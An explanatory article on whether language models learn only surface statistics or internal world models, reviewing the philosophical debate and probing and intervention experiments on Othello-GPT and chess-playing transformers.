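# Surface statistics or world models: what next-token predictors learn

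## The claim that language models learn only surface statistics

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a sequence, given the tokens before it. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, but in some experiments they are moves in a game or turns in a taxi's route. After training on a very large body of text, the network can write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs, but researchers disagree about what it has learned. Some think it has stored only surface statistics, meaning regularities in which tokens occur near or after which others, with no model of the process that produced them. Others think it has built a world model, an internal representation of the states of that process and how they change, which it uses to predict. A state is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what can come next, such as the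 position on a game board. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes this dispute as central to research on language processing.

### How a next-token predictor works

During training the network reads the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then looks at the token that did come next. Its measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, averaged over the text:

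$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a token that the network predicted with certainty, 1 bit for a token it gave a probability of one half, and 2 bits for a token it gave a probability of one quarter. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in small steps that lower the loss. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, not on how the network computed them.

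Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the lists at earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately, taking weighted sums and applying a simple non-linear function to them, such as setting negative values to zero. The layer adds its results to the list it received. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final position's list, then converts the scores into probabilities.

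The numbers that the network computes on the way to its prediction are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. So if the network represents the current state of a particular game or story, that representation must be in the activations, and the rules for updating it must be in the weights.

### Octopus, parrots and provable limits

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for the sceptical claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They separate form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions people use them to express. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises the argument, a language model trains on form alone, nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and so a language model cannot grasp meaning.

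*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells their thought experiment, in which two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. The octopus, which has never had contact with anything the words refer to, manages small talk but fails when the remaining islander asks for help fending off a bear. It fails partly because it has overheard so little. The training data of a model trained on much of the public web includes plenty of advice about bears, but a useful answer from that model wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the answer could still come from patterns among words.

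Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the argument to the language models of their day. Older n-gram models predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. Transformers use much longer stretches of text and produce writing that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. Bender and colleagues argue that this coherence comes from the reader, who interprets any text by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions. They describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". In support, they cite experiments in which researchers removed spurious cues from language tests and found that the models had relied on them.

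The paper says that a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the reader's mind, or "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so. This is a reason to deny intent, but a much weaker reason to deny a world model, since a network with no intentions could still track the positions of the pieces in a game whose moves it reads.

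Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from the objection to Bender and Koller that text contains indirect evidence about meaning. For example, programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and since most such assertions hold, a learner could work out from them what assignment does. To test the limits of this evidence, Merrill and colleagues give an idealised learner more help than any text would, by letting it query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then be able to determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context.

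The learner succeeds for languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as 2+6 is 8 in any sum. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each equals the target expression, and records the position of the first match. The search always ends because the target equals itself. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

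The learner can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number M, possibly infinite. The function `leq()` returns whether n, a number written in the surrounding program, is less than M. If M is infinite, `leq()` equals `True` in every program, so whenever the learner asks whether the two are equal, the answer is yes. Let N be the largest n in the programs it asks about. If M were N + 1, the learner would get the same answers and produce the same representations. But in a program with n = N + 1, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is N + 1, so no learner can be right about every language in the family.

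The proof is sound but narrow, because it requires a perfect score over an unbounded number of contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, a binary search can find M in a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of n. They also say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there. The theorem doesn't rule anything out for a board game or a street map, because these have finitely many states.

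### The case for world models

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on move sequences from the board game Othello. Their paper, *Emergent World Representations*, suggests that language models may instead build "understandable models of the process producing the sequences". The main argument for expecting this is that such models would improve prediction, so training should favour them. For example, text about the Golden Gate Bridge comes in hundreds of languages and describes it in many ways. A network that connects all of these to one internal representation can use what it learned from any of them to predict what follows the others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that training pushes a network to tell two situations apart wherever doing so lowers the prediction error. *An Introduction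 to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) goes further and treats next-token prediction as a single framework in which a network can learn language, the dynamics of an environment and the choice of actions together. The argument from prediction shows only that a world model would help, and training might still find a simpler way to predict the text.

Van Duijn and colleagues report three other replies to the sceptics, all about meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that text contains those relations. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that words refer through a community's history of using them, so the words of a model trained on that community's writings may refer too. Pavlick (2023) proposes settling the question by studying what models represent. An early review by Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021),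 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, but also no reason to be sure that they could. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), however, argues that even the richest world model would not supply meaning. It calls such a model "a representation without a practice" whose significance depends on the people who interpret it. Experiments on a network's activations cannot refute that position, but they can test the narrower claim that the network has no model of the world.

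The dispute is now about the computation inside the models rather than what they can do. A sceptic can grant that by late 2026 models had produced new proofs of major mathematical results and still hold that they learn only surface statistics.

Evidence from less demanding tasks has been mixed. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few direction words in a grid world written out as text. The model extended the pattern to direction words it had not been shown, even when the experimenters rotated the whole world, but failed when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions. This suggests that the model grasped how directions relate. McCoy and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the decoding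 procedure is the same for both. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, do far better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is as text.

### Two predictors with the same loss

A toy example shows why a good prediction score cannot establish whether a model has learned only surface statistics. A lamp is initially off. The token "press" toggles it, and the token "wait" leaves it unchanged. After four of these tokens, the text gives the lamp's state as ON or OFF, so a line of training text might be "press wait press press ON". If each step is equally likely to be a press or a wait, there are 16 equally likely sequences. The eight with an odd number of presses end in ON, and the rest end in OFF.

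No predictor can do better than even odds on each of the four steps, so the average loss on them is at least 4 bits per line. The history determines the report, so a predictor can achieve zero loss on it. A table that lists the correct report for each of the 16 histories does this, as does a tracker that stores one bit, flips it at every "press", and outputs it at the end.

| Predictor | What it stores | Loss on a four-step line | Loss on the report after six steps |
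|---|---|---|---|
| Counts over the last three steps | how often ON and OFF followed each | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| Table of whole histories | 16 rows | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Tracker | one bit and a rule for flipping it | 4 bits | 0 bits |

The counts fail because hiding a single step leaves ON and OFF equally likely in the report. The table and the tracker have the same training loss, but a tester can distinguish them by supplying a six-step history and comparing the probabilities of ON and OFF. The table has no row for that history and does no better than chance, while the tracker still works. Covering histories of 20 steps would take 1,048,576 rows in the table, but still only one bit in the tracker.

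The table is a small version of "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which appears intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous list. Beckmann and Queloz use it to illustrate the extreme form of the sceptical claim. Real language is far too varied for a complete list, which is some reason to expect trackers. But many predictors fall between a lookup table and a tracker. For example, one that follows the lamp correctly for four steps and ignores everything afterwards also scores 4 bits in training.

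A network's design does not determine whether it memorises its training examples or finds a solution that generalises. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which networks fitted randomly assigned labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. The same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. Training can also move a network from one solution to the other. In grokking, a network that has long done little more than memorise its examples abruptly changes to a solution that works on unseen ones, and typically becomes simpler internally. To learn which solution a particular network has reached, researchers have to test it beyond its training data or look at its activations.

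### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually look inside a network with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the property's true value, record the activations at some layer, train the probe on part of the recordings and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. As a baseline, researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights, whose activations contain some information about the input even though the network has learned nothing. If the probe succeeds on the trained network and does much worse on the random one, the property is decodable.

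A probe can decode a property that the network doesn't use, or even compute. Suppose a network solves the lamp task by copying all four tokens to the last position and looking up the answer. A flexible probe with access to those copies could learn the odd-and-even rule itself and output the lamp's state at every step, although the network never computed it before the end. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019. Linear probes are preferred because they can't learn the rule themselves, since no weighted sum over the steps can separate odd numbers of presses from even ones without error. But even when a linear probe succeeds, the network may compute the lamp's state as a by-product and base its prediction on something else.

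An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers change the activations, for instance so that the probe reads OFF where it read ON, then let the network finish its computation and check whether the output changes to match. Kenneth Li (2023), in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, explains the difference between probing and intervening with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their moves in a board game, and after many visits it begins to call legal moves itself. On the windowsill, the friends discover a grid of two kinds of birdseed that matches their board. The grid alone does not show that the crow relies on it, so one friend rearranges the seeds. The crow's next move is legal only on the rearranged board.

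Interventions also work on large commercial models. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When the researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The network clearly uses this representation, but the experiment does not test whether it also has a model of how situations involving the bridge unfold.

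### Four questions, and rival definitions

The experiments on next-token predictors bear on four questions, all of which already arise for the lamp:

- Can a probe decode the state of the world from the activations? For the lamp, this means reading ON or OFF after the second or third step, before any report is due.
- Does the network use that state? If it does, reversing the encoded state halfway through should reverse the final report.
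- Is the world model coherent, treating two histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they lead to different ones? "Press press" and "wait wait" both leave the lamp off, so the network should expect the same reports after either, whatever steps follow. Vafa and colleagues (2024) later turned this requirement into a formal test, which they applied to models of taxi rides in Manhattan.
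- Does one general procedure compute the state, or do many local rules? A network might combine rules such as "exactly three presses: ON" and "all waits: OFF" until they cover all 16 histories. Each rule is a heuristic, useful in some cases only, and a large set of them whose summed effects give the answer is a bag of heuristics.

The definition of a world model determines how many of these a network must satisfy to have one, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that the term has no precise definition. The most permissive one comes from *From Tokens to States* (2026), which treats the text so far as the state, choosing the next token as the action, and appending that token as the change of state. Every language model that writes one token after another is then a world model, including the lamp table, so this definition cannot distinguish world models from surface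 statistics.

Research on robots and game-playing agents uses "world model" in a more demanding sense. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The model only needs to capture the aspects of the environment that matter for prediction and control. The lamp tracker fits this description if the agent makes the presses itself, but a network that only reads about other people's presses fits less easily.

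*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a world model in terms of the network's internal computation. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into motor commands uses a world model if it computes a simplified state from the images, such as its place on a floor plan, and then computes the commands from that state alone. The definition adds conditions to exclude cases in which such a state follows trivially from the data or the task. These conditions matter in the lamp example, where the report is the lamp's state, so even the table "represents" that state when it answers.

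Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model", which requires only that the state can be decoded, from a strong one that also requires coherence, causal use and generalisation to new situations. By their reading, the evidence for language models mostly supports the weak sense, though models reach the strong one where the training data cover a domain densely enough. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, from none in a system that only memorises to a great deal in one whose compact internal model predicts well under many conditions. Freeborn places most deep learning systems in between, with an understanding that is genuine but fractured into pieces that each work locally. Beckmann and Queloz likewise find memorised fragments, shallow heuristics and more general mechanisms in the same network, and therefore ask which of them produces the behaviour in a given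 task.

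## Othello: a board state inside a model that saw only moves

The board game Othello suits this dispute because a list of moves doesn't show the board, but anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the list. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists and then looked for the board state in its activations.

### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the four centre squares, and black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc changes colour. A player with no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

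Li and colleagues label the rows with letters and the columns with numbers. Black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4, so black can open on C5, D6, E3 or F4. If black plays C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between black discs on C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. Later, one move can flip discs along several lines at once, and a square may change colour many times, so its colour can depend on much of the game's history.

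Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each position in the sequence as a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. Nothing in the input shows that the tokens stand for squares, that C4 lies below B4, or that two players are taking turns.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players, which they called the championship data. Random games contain no strategy, so a predictor can do no better than spread its probability over the legal moves, and it has almost nothing to learn except which moves are legal.

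Over all the steps of games held back from training, the move with the highest predicted probability was illegal 93.29% of the time for an untrained network, 5.17% for the network trained on championship games, and 0.01% for the one trained on random games.

A network could in principle reach such a score by storing transcripts, as the lamp table does. Li and colleagues therefore built another set of 20 million random games that excluded every game beginning with C5, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. It had never seen a game that began with C5, so it can't have been looking up memorised transcripts. The test doesn't rule out subtler surface statistics, however, since rules of thumb about which squares become playable after which others might carry over from one opening to another.

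### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the network's activations, did better, but their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Training on millions of games had apparently added little information that linear probes could detect.

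Nonlinear probes, each a small network with one hidden layer, had much lower error on the trained networks. Their error on the untrained network was still about 26%. On the network trained on random games, it fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, which suggests that Othello-GPT computes the board state in stages. The lowest error on the network trained on championship games was 9.4%.

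These results left a doubt, because a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the network stored something simpler, from which the probe computed the colours. Nanda found a single unit in the network that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. The two patterns are the same from the point of view of the player about to move.

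Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% with "black" and "white" labels to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours". Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time.

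The black-and-white probes failed for a simple mathematical reason. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, just as no weighted sum over the steps can separate odd from even numbers of presses in the lamp task. A linear probe for black and white can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. If it correctly classifies the 53% of squares that are empty and guesses the colour of the rest, its accuracy will be about 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

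The choice between "mine" and "black" affects what the probes prove. The state of a square is not a weighted sum of the moves, so a linear probe with 99.6% accuracy must be reading something that the network has already computed. A failed probe is weaker evidence. For months the evidence suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated nonlinear form, because researchers had trained their linear probes on the wrong labels. "Mine" suits Othello-GPT better than "black", though black and white seem natural to someone looking at the board, because the model predicts both players' moves and the legal moves for one become the legal moves for the other if every disc changes colour.

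### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues changed it while the network was running. Take the game that opens with C5, after which D5 is black and white can play C4, C6 or E6. An edit that turns D5 white would go as follows:

1. The researcher gives the network the unaltered list of moves and lets it compute its activations up to the fourth layer.
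2. At the last position in the sequence, the researcher adjusts the activations until the probe reads D5 as white.
3. The network computes the next layer. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which still reflect the old board, so the researcher repeats the adjustment there and at every later layer.
4. The researcher compares the network's most probable next moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

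With D5 white, the legal moves for white are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 is no longer legal, because it would trap no black discs. If the network predicts from the edited board, the five legal moves should be its most probable ones. If it predicts from the list of moves without using that board, C6 should still be among its five most probable moves.

For each case, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top moves as there were legal moves on the edited board. They counted both the illegal moves among these and the legal moves missing from them as errors, so each wrong choice counted twice. Over 1,000 cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. After the edit, the average was 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

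They made the adjustment by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but applied it to the activations $x$ while leaving the weights alone:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Nanda was wary of this procedure at first, since so powerful a method can push a network into conditions unlike its normal operation. The linear probes made a much cruder edit possible. For each square, a probe supplies one fixed direction $v$ for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". Nanda and colleagues simply added the wanted direction to the activations at every layer:

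$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

This worked equally well and could also erase a disc from the board. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) recreated the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

| Edit to the board in the activations | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc by gradient descent, position that legal play can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
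| Flip a disc by gradient descent, position that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition in the second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "just flipped" direction for one disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Linear probes can also detect which discs the latest move flipped, a result the researchers had not expected (last row). Subtracting the probe's direction for one flipped disc should restore its old colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the restored board, though less reliably than after a direct edit.

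Editing the board state inside Othello-GPT gives stronger evidence than probing for it, because an edit tests whether the network's later layers use the board. A successful probe might be reading information that the network never uses. When the researchers changed one square, the predicted moves changed too, and almost always matched the legal moves for the edited board. Finding those moves requires checking lines of discs in up to eight directions, so an edit that merely disturbed the activations would be unlikely to produce the correct set by luck.

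The most telling positions are those that legal play cannot reach. The example above is one, since a black disc on C5 always turns D5 black. No statistics about lists of legal moves could have prepared the network for such boards, yet its later layers identified the legal moves there as accurately as on ordinary boards.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares affect a given prediction. They changed each occupied square in turn and recorded how much the probability of one chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal, namely the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it learned to predict moves good players would choose.

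A related experiment shows that a probe can read a board from a network that does not use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different sizes. The smallest had one layer with one attention head, and 95% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe read the board from this network about as accurately as from the first layer of a full-sized network, where it classifies about 91% of squares correctly. Edits to that board did not change the small network's predictions as they should have, although a four-layer network did respond to such edits.

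In the eight-layer network, Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board representation in either of the last two layers had no effect, although probes are near their most accurate there, presumably because the network has already used the board by then. Their edits, made one layer at a time, worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They therefore suggested that the network might fall back on surface statistics late in the game, when few moves remain. Nanda and colleagues edited all layers together, and in the second half of the game the network's predictions still came close to the legal moves for the edited board. The board evidently still matters at that stage, although the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

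### From random games to human ones

Human games resemble ordinary text more than random games do, because players choose their moves for reasons that the transcript leaves out. The Othello results are much weaker for human games. The network trained on championship games made more illegal predictions, and probes read its board less accurately. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their techniques on this network. Vafa and colleagues later found that it treats the same board differently when different openings lead to it. Perhaps world models form only in networks trained on huge sets of artificial data.

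Karvonen suspected that the human dataset had been too small and turned to chess, for which billions of recorded games exist. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed training language models on chess and shown that, with a suitable notation, simple prompts can test what a model has tracked. The notation gives each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it goes to, so a researcher can end the prompt after the first square and check whether the model assigns high probability to squares that piece could move to. That work inspired Li and colleagues, who wanted to see how the network represented the board internally.

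Karvonen trained networks of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, 120 times the number in the larger of Li and colleagues' two collections of human Othello games. The tokens were single characters of the written record, so the networks had to learn to spell moves as well as choose them. The 8-layer network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network's 99.8%. The larger network won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating old games.

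Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained separate linear probes for white's turns and black's turns to classify each chess square as empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network, compared with about 75% in an untrained one.

Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations. This removed the piece from the encoded board but left the written record of moves unchanged. If the network predicts from the encoded board, it should then move a different piece, and the move should be legal with the first piece gone. Over 5,000 positions, 92% of the moves sampled from the 16-layer network were legal on the edited board. Without the edit, only about 41% were legal on that board, mostly because the network kept moving the deleted piece. Deleting one pawn also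 had the side effect of making the other pawns harder for the probes to read.

These networks also encoded the players' skill. A linear probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Skill helps to predict a player's next moves, so it is part of the state in the sense used here, even though the game record doesn't include it. Karvonen averaged the activations over games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations or subtracted it from them while the network played Stockfish. In ordinary games, adding it raised the 16-layer network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

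The effect was much larger when each game began with 20 random moves. Adding the difference then raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that the network treats the random moves as evidence that the players are weak, and so predicts more weak moves. It could play better, but its task was to predict what such players would do.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, examined the edits more closely on a 12-layer network trained on human chess games. Without an edit, the network placed 99.7% of its total probability on legal moves. They then edited its internal representation of the board to delete the piece it was about to move. After the edit, an average of 88.8% of the probability fell on moves legal on the edited board, compared with 41.0% without the edit.

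In one example from Davis and colleagues, a white pawn on e4 can capture a black pawn on d5. The network gave this capture a probability of 75.8%. They then edited the activations to place the black pawns on d7 and e5, which blocks the e4 pawn. Moves by the e4 pawn almost disappeared from the predictions, and the pawn on d2 received 76%.

They also ran a control that the Othello experiments lacked. Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit left the network's top-ranked move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% for the real edit. So the effect depends on the direction the probe finds, not just on the size of the edit.

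Davis and colleagues had less success when they looked for features to edit without using board labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Edits based on these features left about 41% of the probability on legal moves, hardly better than no edit at all. They suspect that the features did not line up with pieces and squares, because the autoencoder's training does not reward that. The successful edits, which used the probe's directions, also fell well short of the 99.7% that the network achieves on real boards, so those directions capture much of what the network uses, but probably not everything.

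Davis and colleagues also compared sequences of moves that lead to the same position by different routes. The model's activations at the end of such sequences were more alike than those of sequences in general, and the difference grew from modest in the early layers to very large in the late ones. A coherent world model should have this property. But similar activations can lead to different predictions, so comparing the predictions directly would be a stronger test of coherence.

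### More networks and other rules

The early results all came from small networks of one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to much larger ones such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text usually didn't help, and it often made results worse when the models had few games to learn from.

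The amount of Othello data mattered far more than the choice of model. Without pretraining on text, the seven models made illegal predictions 24–38% of the time after training on 20,000 random games and 8–16% of the time after 2 million. Even after training on the full dataset, 3–6% of the results were illegal when the models had to produce two moves in a row. That is much higher than their error rate of below 0.1% on single moves would suggest.

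The seven models predicted an illegal move only about 4–6% of the time after training on the whole human collection of a little over 110,000 games, but 14–21% of the time after training on 200,000 random games. Human play is repetitive, so a network can often find a legal move by picking a popular one. For the championship network, a low rate of illegal moves is therefore weaker evidence of an internal board state than the same rate would be for a network trained on random games.

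Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, so they compared the models with one another. After linearly mapping one model's activations onto another's, they found similarity scores of roughly 70–97%. They regard this as stronger support for a learned board than the earlier experiments. That seems too generous, because the models had seen only 20,000 games each and were still making many illegal predictions. Two networks that had stored the same statistics from the same transcripts could also have similar activations, and Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations to rule this out.

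Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, varied the game instead. Besides classic Othello they used three relatives:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of the player's own colour.
- In Iago, the rules are those of classic Othello, but the tokens stand for different squares.

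Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of the classic game and one related game. Each network predicted both of its games almost as well as networks that had learned only one. To test whether such a network keeps a separate board for each game, they trained linear probes on one game and used them to edit the board while the network was predicting the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with probes trained on the game being predicted, even for DelFlank, where the probes for the two games pointed in noticeably different directions. So the network largely uses the same encoding of the board for games whose moves have different consequences.

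The probes' directions for Iago at first looked unrelated to those for the classic game, with a similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical). After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. When Chawla and colleagues fed the network a classic game and rotated its activations midway, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. They conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that doesn't depend on the tokens. The rotation alone doesn't establish this, because relabelling the squares also preserves the structure of the move statistics. The edits across games with different rules are better evidence.

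Sharing a board between the classic game and NoMidFlip is a problem when a sequence of moves is legal in both but leads to different positions. Many sequences are ambiguous in this way. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles them to a small group of components in its fourth and fifth layers, which respond to the squares where the two games differ. After ambiguous sequences, the network gave classic moves 48% of the probability it assigned to moves legal in exactly one game. The researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1% by adjusting these components. The same adjustment to a similar component nearby had no effect.

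DelFlank differed because its random games almost never stay legal in the classic game for more than a dozen moves, so a longer sequence that is legal in the classic game nearly always comes from one. On those sequences, probes recovered the classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network keeps both boards only where both are likely to be needed, as expected from training to reduce prediction error. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of games mixed in equal shares, so how a network would organise many overlapping sets of rules is still unknown.

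A world model of Othello must represent how the board can change as well as its current state. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) tested how well Othello-GPT follows the rules over whole games. The model generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 were legal from start to finish. That corresponds to about one illegal move in 500. The rate is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues found because sampling sometimes picks a move other than the most probable one.

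Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into otherwise legal games. Some placed a disc on an occupied square, some placed it on an empty square where it trapped nothing, and some would have been legal only for the opponent. A linear probe on the activations after the move gave a random illegal move a higher score than a random legal one 94% of the time. Another probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

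Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without labels, using only how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. They tended to move unusually little after an illegal move. A score based on this distance ranked illegal moves above legal ones 68% of the time, and 75% with features from the best sparse autoencoder. The network gives illegal moves almost no probability, so these detectors may partly be responding to the arrival of an improbable token. Improbability alone would not easily explain how a probe can tell the three kinds of violation apart. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their results show that violations can be decoded, but not that the network uses this information.

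### What a toy game can say about text

Even if these results hold for Othello-GPT, they may not tell us much about language models. Nanda notes that Othello has far fewer states than the world people write about, and that every position has an exact set of legal moves. Nanda also notes that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task needs, while a language model always has too little for everything in its training text. Kenneth Li adds in The Gradient that an Othello board captures everything in the move list that affects which moves are legal next, whereas researchers know at best a small part of what a language model would have to represent.

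The training data also differ. The random games contain no mistakes or popular lines of play, so a model can't predict moves from their popularity, and tracking the board is the best way to lower the loss. Text is full of errors, omissions and stock phrases, and a model can often predict the next word from a stock phrase alone. The networks trained on human Othello games show some of this difference.

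The main reply is that Othello was meant to test the general claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. The edits show that it produced more than that in Othello, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim. The result doesn't show how often the same thing happens in models trained on text, and Nanda describes it as only suggestive evidence on that point.

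The chess experiments are a little closer to language modeling than the Othello ones. Human chess games contain blunders, habits and fashionable openings, yet networks trained on them still learned a representation of the board that researchers could edit, as well as an estimate of the players' skill. But these networks had millions of games from which to learn one small world, while a language model reads about most situations only a few times.

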